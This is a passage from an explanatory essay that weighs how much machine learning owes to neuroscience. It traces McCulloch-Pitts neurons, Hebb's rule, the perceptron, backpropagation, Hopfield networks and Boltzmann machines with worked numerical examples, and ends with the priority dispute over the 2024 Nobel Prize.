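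These studies reveal little about the founding contribution of neuroscience, because their earliest language models were already neural networks. Anything that McCulloch, Pitts or Rosenblatt supplied is therefore part of the baseline. The studies are more informative about what brain research might have added to language models since 2012, because any such contribution would have to fall within the algorithmic part of the gains. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the move from LSTMs to transformers makes up 72% of that part, the size of the contribution depends largely on how much the transformer drew on brain research. The essay in Asterisk, which otherwise argues that AI still has much to learn from the brain, says that the transformer "owes little to the brain".

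### The methods that scaled were neural networks

Defenders of neuroscience can accept most of Sutton's history and still ask where his general methods came from. The 1997 chess program relied little on learning, but neural networks eventually outperformed other methods in Go, speech and vision. Shimon Ullman, writing in *Science* in 2019, describes deep networks as the product of a highly reductionist approach to modelling the circuits of the cortex. On this view, the study of the brain supplied a learning method simple enough to scale with computing power, and that contribution still counts even though researchers later neglected biological detail.

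The comparison between LSTMs and transformers gives this reply some support. If one design needs hundreds of times as much compute as another, computing power cannot explain all the progress, and choosing the right general method matters more as the available compute grows. But both designs are neural networks, so their resemblance to the brain cannot explain the difference between them. The hidden Markov models that prevailed in speech recognition were general learning methods not based on neurons, so biology was not the only source of methods that could make use of more computation.

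Some ideas from the brain may also have failed only because nobody tried them at a large enough scale. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* opens by comparing principles about information processing to seeds, some of which might grow into something powerful while others won't. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an innovation can look modest, or even harmful, in small models and still help large ones. This is a reason to test promising ideas at scale, but it isn't evidence that they work, since supporters of any disappointing idea could make the same argument.

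### Gershman's argument

AI researchers usually say they want computational principles from the brain rather than anatomical or chemical details. Gershman begins by asking how anyone could learn such a principle, and argues that no "innocent eye" can see one simply by looking at recordings of neural activity. Statistical software doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide what kind of structure it should look for and then interpret the results. Doing so requires a theory, which has to exist before the data can support it.

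He then lists influential theories in neuroscience whose technical concepts came from outside biology. Claude Shannon's information theory inspired the idea that neurons encode signals efficiently. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, inspired models of how the visual system responds to fine and coarse patterns. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, inspired a family of memory models, and statistical decision theory inspired models of how the brain accumulates evidence before making a choice. If neuroscientists need information theory to recognise efficient coding in the brain, engineers who already know the theory may be able to develop efficient codes without studying the brain.

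Gershman argues that the two historical cases he examines fit this pattern, because convolutional networks contradicted the neural recordings that inspired them and the main algorithm of reinforcement learning came from work on the engineering problem. He therefore recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. When several algorithms do about equally well on the usual tests, evidence that the brain uses something like one of them can serve as another test. He calls this a weaker guide than inspiration but a more plausible one.

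Gershman's example is the apparent randomness of neural activity. Researchers have suggested that it helps the brain explore new options, or represent uncertainty by drawing samples from a range of possibilities, and both ideas came from engineering. Gershman does think that engineers can take useful direction from the brain when they care about energy use. When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute, he told the directors that if they wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't do so.

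Gershman's conclusion also depends on which cases he left out. He names four standard examples of biologically inspired AI but sets aside two, the early neural networks and a family of parallel algorithms, because they involve general ideas about neural computation rather than specific contributions. That is reasonable in a short paper, but the early networks are the strongest part of the opposing case. His point about theories also fits them less well. McCulloch and Pitts brought mathematical logic to the neuron from outside, as he would predict, but they produced a new kind of model that engineers then adopted.

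### What a loose hint can do

A vague hint can save a great deal of work, though Gershman worries that loose inspiration may amount to nothing. If ten research programmes look equally promising and only one will succeed, a hint that picks out the right one spares researchers the other nine, even if it doesn't help them carry it out. This is how Hassabis and colleagues expect the brain to guide the search for workable designs. It would also explain how the recorded cells could have helped researchers develop convolutional networks that differ so much from them.

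The reply works only if the hint was right more often than chance, with its failures counted. Gershman mentions two companies founded on principles similar to DeepMind's, Vicarious and Numenta, as well as investments by Intel and IBM in brain-like chips. A fair assessment would consider what all of these produced, not only what DeepMind did, and whether knowledge of the brain changed anyone's choice of design. If it didn't, a successful researcher's interest in the brain may have had no effect on the result.

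### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a contribution from neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology, so Sutton's appeal to animal learning would support their case, but it would not support the claim that recording more neurons will improve AI. Zador and colleagues give great weight to general ideas, such as learning by changing connections, while Gershman concentrates on specific contributions. New evidence will not settle these differences. People who use "neuroscience" in different senses can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the field's influence.

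Whether a particular finding in neuroscience changed a particular method in machine learning is a factual question. Both sides accept, for example, that recordings from the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks. They disagree about how much of what the recordings showed the networks kept, and whether those features made the networks work.

They also disagree about whether the methods would have been developed without neuroscience. Sutton's argument suggests that cheap computation would sooner or later have made some general learning method succeed, whatever its origin. Gershman's suggests that the necessary mathematics was already available outside biology. Hassabis and colleagues think that workable designs are rare, in which case the field could have taken decades longer without the brain as a guide.

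Finally, neuroscience's past contribution to machine learning may not predict its future one. Ankit Patel accepts that neuroscience helped found the field but doubts that costly new experiments will do much for it. The Asterisk essay is more hopeful and argues that AI researchers have barely explored the training signals that guide what a brain learns.

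## Early neural networks and the cognitive psychologists who revived them

Early neural networks are the best candidates for a founding contribution from brain research to machine learning. Between 1943 and 1958, a psychiatrist, a mathematician and two psychologists used what they knew about nerve cells to propose how networks of such cells could compute and learn. In the 1980s, a group led by cognitive psychologists showed what networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections could learn, and modern AI systems still use the group's training method. The earlier researchers relied on biology much more than the later ones did.

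### McCulloch and Pitts's logical neurons

Warren McCulloch was a neuropsychiatrist and Walter Pitts a mathematician. As Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, historians and scientists often call their paper a landmark in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began with the physiology of their day. A neuron sends an impulse only if its excitation exceeds a threshold, and the neuron, not the stimulus, determines the size of the impulse. One active synapse is never enough, so several neighbouring ones must act within about a quarter of a millisecond. Other synapses inhibit the cell. From this they took five simplifying assumptions:

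- A neuron either fires or does not.
- It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active together, whatever it did before.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing.
- The connections never change.

These neurons can act as logic gates. Suppose a neuron needs two active synapses to fire. If A and B each have one synapse on it, it fires only when both fire, which is AND. If they each have two, either one alone can make it fire, which is OR. If A has two excitatory synapses and B has one inhibitory synapse, it fires for "A and not B".

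Combining gates gives more complicated functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. In the table, 1 means a neuron fires. Neurons C and D respond to A and B, and one synaptic delay later E responds to C and D.

| A | B | C (A and not B) | D (B and not A) | E (C or D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
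| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts used the same method to model the illusion that a cold object feels warm when it touches the skin for only a moment. In their network, the neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped a step later. They pointed out that quite different networks could produce the illusion, so their design did not show how the skin and brain actually produce it.

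McCulloch and Pitts knew that the assumption of fixed connections was false, since they regarded learning as a lasting physical change. They described a synapse that starts to work after it and the cell it touches have been active at the same time, six years before Hebb published a similar idea. But they proved that a network with fixed connections and loops could behave like one whose connections change, which let them leave learning out of the mathematics.

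Other theorems in the paper show that many physiological details make no difference to what a network can compute. For example, it doesn't matter whether inhibition blocks a neuron completely or only raises its threshold, because every network of one kind has an equivalent of the other. The paper therefore depended on real neuroscience, but of a very general sort, and its only references are three books on logic.

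### Hebb's rule

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Researchers usually write his proposal as

change in weight = learning rate × activity of sending cell × activity of receiving cell

On its own, this rule is unstable because a stronger connection makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the connection further, and nothing in the rule weakens it. Suppose the sending cell's activity is always 1, the receiving cell's activity equals the weight times that input, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each repetition then multiplies the weight by 1.1, so a weight of 0.5 grows to about 1.3 after ten repetitions, 59 after fifty and 6,900 after a hundred.

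A usable version needs some limit on growth, such as a maximum weight, a gradual decay, or a fixed total for which connections compete. Rosenblatt (1958) compared several such schemes in *The Perceptron*. In his "alpha" system, active cells retained everything they gained, so the average strength kept rising. In his "gamma" system, active cells gained at the expense of inactive ones, and the total stayed constant. His rationale for this was biological, since he imagined the cells competing for metabolic materials.

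### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory whose work was funded by the US Office of Naval Research, wanted to explain how brains store information and recognise things. Earlier theorists, including McCulloch and Pitts, had built brain models out of logic, and he objected that such models needed far more exact wiring and timing than a real nervous system has. He assumed that the most important connections are largely random at birth, concluded that "a difference in principle is clearly indicated," and so replaced logic with probability theory. He cited Hebb's work as an inspiration, but complained that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour from physiology.

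In a simple perceptron, points on an artificial retina connect at random to a layer of association units, which drive the responses. Each association unit fires if its input reaches a threshold. Training changes only the strength of each association unit's output, which Rosenblatt called the unit's value.

Suppose four association units fire when a perceptron is shown a square. Two of them drive the response "square" and two drive "circle". The "circle" units have the larger total value, so the perceptron gives the wrong answer and the experimenter applies negative reinforcement. Under the most efficient rule in Rosenblatt's paper, the two "circle" units, which produced the response, each lose a fixed amount of value, here 0.3, and the two "square" units each gain the same amount.

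| Active unit | Response it drives | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | Square | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Circle | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Circle | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The total for "square" rises from 1.5 to 2.1 and the total for "circle" falls from 2.0 to 1.4, so the perceptron will recognise this square next time. As in Hebb's rule, only active units change. But the direction of the change now depends on whether the answer was right. Textbooks generally give a later, simpler version, which changes nothing after a correct answer:

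new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct output − actual output) × input

Rosenblatt tested his theory in simulations on an IBM 704 computer. He also built a perceptron that filled a room and used motors to adjust its 512 modifiable connections, according to Neuro4ML.

Biology led him to work on random networks that learn, but he followed it less closely in the details. He had two ways to arrange the feedback from the responses, and for most of his analysis he used the one that seemed less plausible anatomically, because it was easier to analyse. He also described a more biologically plausible version of the reinforcement rule and found it less efficient.

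### What Minsky and Papert showed

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a network with one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain simple functions. The standard example is exclusive or, which requires a unit to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each input must be able to fire it alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

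McCulloch and Pitts's neurons avoid the problem by having C and D between the inputs and E. Rosenblatt's perceptron also had units in between, but their incoming connections were random and fixed, so they helped only if some happened to detect the right combinations. Minsky and Papert accepted that networks with more layers could compute these functions but doubted that anyone could train such networks. Neuro4ML judges that they were largely but not entirely wrong. They had also discussed connectedness, the problem of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, and training still rarely finds a solution unless the designer practically builds it into the architecture.

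In many accounts, Minsky and Papert's book ended funding for neural networks and delayed the field for decades. Papert later retold this history as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), with two sister sciences, a natural one that took its features from the brain and an artificial one that came from computers. His story presents the dispute as being about whether AI should imitate nature. But Minsky and Papert's objection was mathematical, and answering it didn't require a new finding about the brain.

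### The San Diego group and the perception of letters

Interest in neural networks revived among psychologists who wanted to explain how people read. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton to model human cognition. Rumelhart and McClelland worked together at the University of California, San Diego, where the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) Research Group formed around them.

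In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), McClelland recalls that he was "never thinking about building an AI". He had a background in sensory neurophysiology and animal learning. Recordings from single neurons in the cat's cortex showed continuous responses that depended on context, and he could not reconcile these with the leading theory that the mind manipulates symbols by clear rules. Rumelhart had reached a similar view by studying reading, and in 1977 he proposed that a reader uses all the available information at once to work out a letter, word or phrase. If McClelland's recollection is accurate, recordings from the brain helped turn him against symbolic rules. However, he was speaking more than 40 years later, and the results he and Rumelhart set out to reproduce came from experiments on human readers.

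One of these results was the word-superiority effect, in which people recognise a letter better in a word than in a random string. The effect remains when experimenters flash WORK and ask whether the last letter was K or D. Either letter would make a word, so guessing from the first three letters alone doesn't explain the effect.

McClelland and Rumelhart published their explanation, the interactive activation model, in 1981. It has units for the strokes that make up letters, units for letters in each position, and units for words. Units that fit together excite each other, and units that conflict inhibit each other. If a blot hides part of the last letter of WORK, the visible strokes might support K and R equally. The first three letters excite the unit for WORK, which sends activation back down to K. No word unit supports R, because WORR isn't a word, so K becomes more active and suppresses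 R. An intact letter in a word also receives activation from the word's unit, but a letter in a random string doesn't.

The model's units behave somewhat like neurons, but nobody claimed to have found a neuron that represents the word WORK. McClelland and Rumelhart also set the connections by hand instead of having the network learn them.

### From letter perception to backpropagation

When Hinton joined the group in the early 1980s, he suggested representing each letter or word by a pattern of activity across many units, instead of by a single unit. The group set out this approach in 1986 in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The approach made learning much more important, because a modeller can connect a unit that stands for WORK to W, O, R and K by hand, but can't do the same for a unit whose meaning depends on all the others. The network needs a procedure to set what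 its hidden units, those between the input and the output, respond to.

Hinton had worked on one such procedure for the Boltzmann machine, a network with random elements. According to McClelland, Hinton then advised Rumelhart to derive a procedure for minimising the network's error. Rumelhart found that he could send the error backwards through the network to adjust the earlier connections. McClelland adds that others developed this method, backpropagation, around the same time, and credits Rumelhart and Hinton with the demonstrations that made people take notice.

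Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams gave some of these demonstrations in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature* in 1986. One network learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, a problem that needs hidden units. Another learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it correctly answered the other four. Its hidden units learned to represent features such as a person's generation and branch of the family, though no one had specified these features. The result gave psychologists a possible account of how people acquire concepts and showed engineers that a network could find useful features by itself.

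To make backpropagation work, Rumelhart and his colleagues had to abandon McCulloch and Pitts's first assumption, that a neuron is either on or off. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes the output of such a unit, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight. They instead used units whose output rises smoothly from zero to one. They made this change because the mathematics of training required it, not because of a discovery about neurons.

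Backpropagation did not transform AI at once. Rumelhart's networks had few inputs and one hidden layer. McClelland points out that networks trained this way needed another 25 years, much larger datasets and far more powerful computers to classify images impressively well.

### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Finkbeiner (1988) described neural networks for general readers as layers of electronic surrogate neurons "whose organization mimics the brain's." But Francis Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most of them "unrealistic in important respects." Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before he turned to neuroscience, knew the work well and had written a chapter for the PDP volumes with Chiye Asanuma. In an interview for Web of Stories, he still called parallel distributed processing "more brain-like" than ordinary computing and expected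 ideas based on it to become more useful, though he said nobody could be sure.

The best-known objection to backpropagation as a model of how brains learn is the weight transport problem. Suppose an early cell drives a later one through a connection of strength 0.8, and the later cell's error signal is 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies the two numbers and assigns the early cell an error signal of 0.4. In a brain, a separate pathway would have to carry this signal back, and its connections would need exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, even as learning changes them. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) notes that no known biological mechanism could ensure this match. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that the network must store its activity until the error returns, and cannot start the backward pass until the forward pass has finished.

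Rumelhart and his colleagues acknowledged the difficulty themselves, and McClelland says that "no one ever thought" backpropagation accurately described how the brain works. He points out that activation in the brain flows in both directions. His own model of reading had that property, so the group's models became less like the brain in this respect when it adopted backpropagation.

The usual reply is that the brain may do something close to backpropagation. From 2016 onwards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network could still learn when error signals returned through random connections, because its forward connections gradually come to match the feedback. That removes the need for perfect symmetry, but Neuro4ML reports that the method does not scale to very deep networks. In 2025 *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presented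 a model whose cells calculate errors in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, by Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), uses separate neurons for errors instead. Their model learns continuously, without distinct forward and backward passes, and they report that it performs about as well as artificial networks when many brain areas are involved. Timing is also a problem, since standard training on sequences requires a record of the network's past states. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a new theory of how cortical networks could learn speech, music or movement from local signals in real time.

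These are models of what a brain could do, and there is less evidence of what it actually does. In March 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported an experiment by Mark Harnett's laboratory. The researchers linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display, and rewarded the mouse with sugar when some of them became more active and others less. The mice learned the task within a week. The two sets of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, and mice could not learn when the team interfered with those signals. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific instructions in the cortex. A general reward signal such as dopamine, which reaches many cells alike, could not easily explain the result. But learning methods other than backpropagation also send individual instructions to neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that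 the brain calculates them by anything like backpropagation.

Recent surveys still treat it as an open question whether the brain uses backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls the algorithm "famously biologically implausible" and says that researchers do not yet know how the brain assigns credit to its connections. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (August 2026) finds that no biologically plausible alternative matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and suitability for existing hardware. Even if the brain does turn out to use backpropagation, that would be convergence. Max and colleagues say that the success of deep learning inspired the hypothesis that it does, so the idea came to neuroscience from AI.

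### How much came from the brain

The artificial neuron easily passes the test of order, because physiologists knew about thresholds and synapses before McCulloch and Pitts proposed it in 1943. It also passes the test of transmission, because they stated the physiology they were using. The evidence of transmission is even better for the perceptron. Rosenblatt explained at the time that he was rejecting logical models because they didn't resemble a nervous system, which shows that a belief about biology changed his design.

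Modern neural networks keep little from this early work beyond the basic design of the unit and the idea of learning by changing connections, though both are important. They have dropped all-or-none firing, absolute inhibition and Rosenblatt's random wiring, and they keep only part of Hebb's rule. Backpropagation, like Hebb's rule, changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the sending unit, but it multiplies that activity by an error signal instead of by the activity of the receiving unit. This formula follows from the chain rule and does not depend on Hebb's work.

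Backpropagation does not use a prior finding about how brains learn, so it fails the criteria of order and content. Psychology deserves more credit for it than neuroscience. The San Diego group came together to model human cognition, and distributed representations gave its members a reason to want hidden units that learn. Their funding is a case of spillover, but more from research into the mind than from research into neurons. The neuroscience they inherited was mostly the general picture of simple connected cells that McCulloch, Pitts, Hebb and Rosenblatt had already supplied.

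The case for both fields is weakest on whether others would have made the same advances without them. People outside psychology also derived backpropagation, so the algorithm did not depend on the San Diego group. But a derivation is of little use until someone applies it to a problem that shows its power. If McClelland is right that the demonstrations won people over, the psychologists' main contribution may have been a problem, learning concepts, for which hidden layers were an obvious thing to try.

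## Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and associative memory

Hinton tried to train hidden units with the Boltzmann machine before he turned to backpropagation. The Boltzmann machine extended a model of memory by the physicist John Hopfield. Both models combine simplified neurons with mathematics that physicists had developed for magnets, so it is hard to say how much credit brain research deserves.

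An associative memory, also called a content-addressable memory, finds a stored item from part of its content, whereas a conventional computer finds it by its address. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) gave the example of a reference to a physics paper, which an ideal memory could retrieve in full from the year and one author's misspelled name. Hopfield mentioned that engineers had already built simple versions in computer hardware, so he added a new way to make one. Hassabis and colleagues nonetheless call this kind of memory a concept from neuroscience.

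### How the network recalls a pattern

Each unit in a Hopfield network has two possible values. Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic easier. Every unit connects to every other, and the weight is the same in both directions. A version of Hebb's rule sets the weights:

weight between two units = sum, over all stored patterns, of (value of one unit × value of the other)

Suppose a network of five units stores two patterns, A and B, and then receives a copy of A with one mistake.

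| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Damaged copy of A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Units 2 and 3 have equal values in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. Units 1 and 5, units 2 and 4, and units 3 and 4 have opposite values in both patterns, so the weight between each pair is −2. All other pairs match in one pattern and differ in the other, so their weights are 0.

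To recall a pattern, the network picks units at random, one at a time, and adds up each one's weighted input from the others. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. In the damaged copy, unit 2 receives (2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) = 4, so it changes to +1 and restores pattern A. No other unit changes, regardless of the order in which the network picks them.

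Hopfield proved that a network like this always settles down, using a quantity that corresponds to the energy of a magnet:

energy = −(sum, over all pairs of units, of weight × value of one × value of the other)

The damaged copy has an energy of 0 and pattern A has an energy of −8. The energy terms that involve a given unit add up to minus its value times its total input. A unit changes sign only when its value and input have opposite signs, so each change lowers the energy by twice the size of the input. For unit 2, the drop is 2 × 4 = 8. Since no update can raise the energy and the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach a state where changing any single unit would not lower the energy. The proof requires the weights between two units to be equal in both directions, because each pair has only one term in the energy.

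According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), Hopfield compared recall to a ball rolling through a landscape into the nearest valley. Some valleys, however, are not memories. If pattern A is damaged in unit 1 instead of unit 2, the network recovers A when unit 1 happens to update first. When unit 5 updates first, the network settles into B with every value reversed, a state that is also stable.

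### How much it can hold

Every stored pattern interferes with the others. Hopfield estimated the effect for 100 units and ten patterns. The pattern the network should recall pushes each unit the right way with a strength of 50, while the other nine add random interference with a typical size of about 21. The interference outweighs that push in about 0.9% of cases, so a whole pattern has roughly a 40% chance of containing no errors. In his simulations, the chance was about 60%.

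With 15 patterns stored in 100 units, about half of the memories settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest settled into quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Physicists later calculated the limit using the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. Europhysics News (2025) gives their result as about 0.14, or 14 patterns for 100 units. Beyond the limit, the network can't usefully retrieve any of its patterns, even the ones it stored first. The five-unit example, with two patterns, is well over the limit, which helps to explain why one mistake can lead to the wrong valley.

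### What came from physics and what came from neurobiology

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hopfield was already working on physical problems in molecular biology when an invitation to a neuroscience meeting got him interested in the brain. The network in his paper uses McCulloch and Pitts's neurons as its units. They update at random times because Hopfield knew of no evidence that real neurons are synchronised, and he criticised perceptron research for assuming that they were. He connected the units densely because studies of the cortex suggested that groups of 100 to 10,000 closely interconnected cells were important. The storage rule is Hebb's, in a form that Hopfield took from earlier models of memory.

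Hopfield took the energy function from physics, along with the reason to expect many stable states. With symmetric weights, his network is mathematically the same as the Ising model, in which each atom of a magnet points one of two ways and influences the others. Physicists already knew that a spin glass, where some of these influences are positive and others negative, can settle into many states. Hopfield's contribution was to choose the influences so that those states were the memories he wanted to store.

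Hopfield also followed physics in looking for properties of neural networks that were insensitive to biological detail. Sound waves, for example, need molecules that collide, but almost any reasonable force between the molecules will produce them. He also checked some of his simplifications. He pointed out that real neurons need not connect to each other in both directions, so he tried a network with one-way connections. It made more errors but still had stable memories.

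The Hopfield network therefore easily passes the test of transmission, and Hebb's rule gives it some biological content. But the biology it mainly relied on dated from the 1940s, and the step that turned that biology into a useful memory came from physics. This is largely what Gershman would expect. The network's later influence on neuroscience also fits his account. Kleinfeld (2024), in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, credits the model with prompting new theories of how brain circuits work.

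Others had proposed similar networks before Hopfield's 1982 paper. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) lists earlier network models inspired by magnetic systems, starting with a 1955 paper in the journal *Brain*. William Little published one in 1974, which Hopfield cited, but Hopfield saw only a limited formal similarity because Little's neurons all updated together. Shun'ichi Amari's 1972 work is the strongest precedent. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out* (2024) describes his algorithm as mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's. Hopfield cited papers that Amari published in 1977 and 1978, but not the 1972 work.

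Amari described the model before Hopfield did, which suggests that it did not depend on Hopfield. This doesn't show that the model could have been developed without brain research, because Amari was also writing about nerve cells. One of his papers, which Hopfield cited, is called "Neural theory of association and concept-formation".

### Boltzmann machines

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, wanted a network that could interpret sensory input. In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) uses the example of a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways. Each line could depict many different edges in three dimensions. The network's visible units represent the lines, its hidden units represent possible edges, and a low-energy state should be a sensible interpretation.

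A Hopfield network can get stuck in a poor interpretation because its energy never rises. Hinton and Sejnowski avoided this by making the units random. With values of 1 and 0, the probability that a unit turns on is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input ÷ T))

where T, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness. At a temperature of 1, a unit with an input of 2 turns on 88% of the time, one with an input of 0 turns on half the time, and one with an input of −2 turns on 12% of the time. The occasional uphill step lets the network escape from a shallow valley. If it runs for long enough, the units keep changing but the probability of each overall state becomes steady. That probability is proportional to e^(−energy ÷ T), a formula from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. A state with one unit less energy is then about 2.7 times as likely.

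The learning procedure, which Hinton and Sejnowski found in 1983 and described in full with David Ackley in 1985, has two phases. In the "wake" phase the visible units hold a real example while the hidden units settle. In the "sleep" phase nothing is held fixed, and the network generates examples of its own. Each weight then changes as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × (how often both units are on awake − how often both are on asleep)

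Suppose two units are on together 70% of the time with real examples and 40% of the time in sleep, when the network generates its own examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.03. Raising the weight when the units are on together with real examples is Hebb's rule. Subtracting the sleep rate adds a limit that Hebb's rule lacks, because the weight stops changing once the network's own examples match the real ones.

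The change to each connection depends only on how often its own two units are active together, so the procedure avoids the backward pass that makes backpropagation hard to reconcile with the brain. In *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton recalled that he and Sejnowski were "completely convinced" that their procedure was how the brain learns and expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine. The brain was part of the motivation, but in the lecture Hinton does not trace the sleep phase to any finding about sleep. The mathematics requires that phase because, on average, the two phases together follow the gradient of the probability that the network assigns to the real examples.

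In practice the Boltzmann machine was too slow, because a large network with large weights takes a very long time to settle and has to settle in both phases of learning.

### Restricted machines and pretraining

Seventeen years later, Hinton found that he could speed up learning by removing the connections between hidden units. In this restricted Boltzmann machine, the hidden units don't affect each other while the visible units hold an example, so they all reach the right probabilities in one step. A shortcut called contrastive divergence replaces the long sleep phase. The hidden units produce a reconstruction of the example on the visible units and then respond to it, and the weights change according to the difference between the two sets of activity. The method is approximate, but it worked well enough for Netflix to use restricted machines, combined with other methods, to predict which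 films its customers would like.

One layer of hidden units can't learn a hierarchy of features, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero, Yee-Whye Teh and Ruslan Salakhutdinov overcame this limit by training one layer at a time. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, used the activity of its hidden units as data for a second machine, and so on. They then used the stack's weights as the starting weights for an ordinary network, which they trained with backpropagation. This network learned faster than one that started from random weights, and needed fewer labelled examples because the stack had already learned useful features without labels.

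In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used this method to recognise fragments of speech sounds better than existing systems could. By 2012 Google was using networks trained this way for speech recognition on Android phones.

By then researchers were finding simpler solutions to the same problem. The smooth units of older networks have a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies these slopes. With weights of about 1, an error signal therefore shrinks at least a millionfold over ten layers. A rectifier has a slope of 1 whenever it is active. Careful choice of the size of the random starting weights also keeps signals from fading or exploding, and large labelled datasets reduce the need to learn features without labels. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio reported that networks of rectifiers could reach their best performance without pretraining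 when they had plenty of labelled data, and stacks of Boltzmann machines then fell out of use.

### Hinton's comparison with enzymes

In his Nobel lecture, Hinton called restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes". In his account, they took researchers from believing deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and were not needed after that. The sequence of events supports him, and the Nobel Committee for Physics also says that many researchers thought training densely connected networks with many layers was out of reach until Hinton's work in the 2000s.

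Hinton's claim needs qualifying because he was describing the importance of his own work, and only one route to deep learning. LeCun's convolutional networks, which had several layers and were trained by backpropagation alone, were reading cheques for American banks from the mid-1990s.

An enzyme speeds up a reaction that could happen without it, so if the comparison is exact, deep learning would have arrived without pretraining, but later. Glorot's result came only five years after the pretraining papers, which might suggest that pretraining saved a few years. But pretraining had revived interest in deep networks, and without it fewer people might have been looking for a way to train them. In any case, only part of the credit for this speed-up belongs to neuroscience, since physics and statistics supplied most of the method.

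### The Nobel Prize and the dispute over priority

Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), emphasises their use of tools from physics. Neuroscientists also saw the prize as a success for their field. Fellous and other journal editors (2024) wrote in *Biological Cybernetics* that work in computational neuroscience and AI had never been recognised so clearly.

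Critics objected that others had done the work first. Fortune (2024) reported complaints, including from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that the prize overlooked Amari and Paul Werbos, whose 1974 thesis was an early source for backpropagation. In March 2025, Schmidhuber called it a Nobel Prize "for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an announcement of a panel discussion. Stephen Grossberg, who began modelling the brain in the 1950s, argued in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that the laureates had not discovered the models they were honoured for.

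Some of this criticism is fair, and Hopfield's paper would have been better if it had cited Amari's 1972 work. But independent rediscovery is common, and a missing citation does not prove copying. The Nobel Committee for Physics did cite both Amari and Little in its background paper, and wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a method that others had already used.

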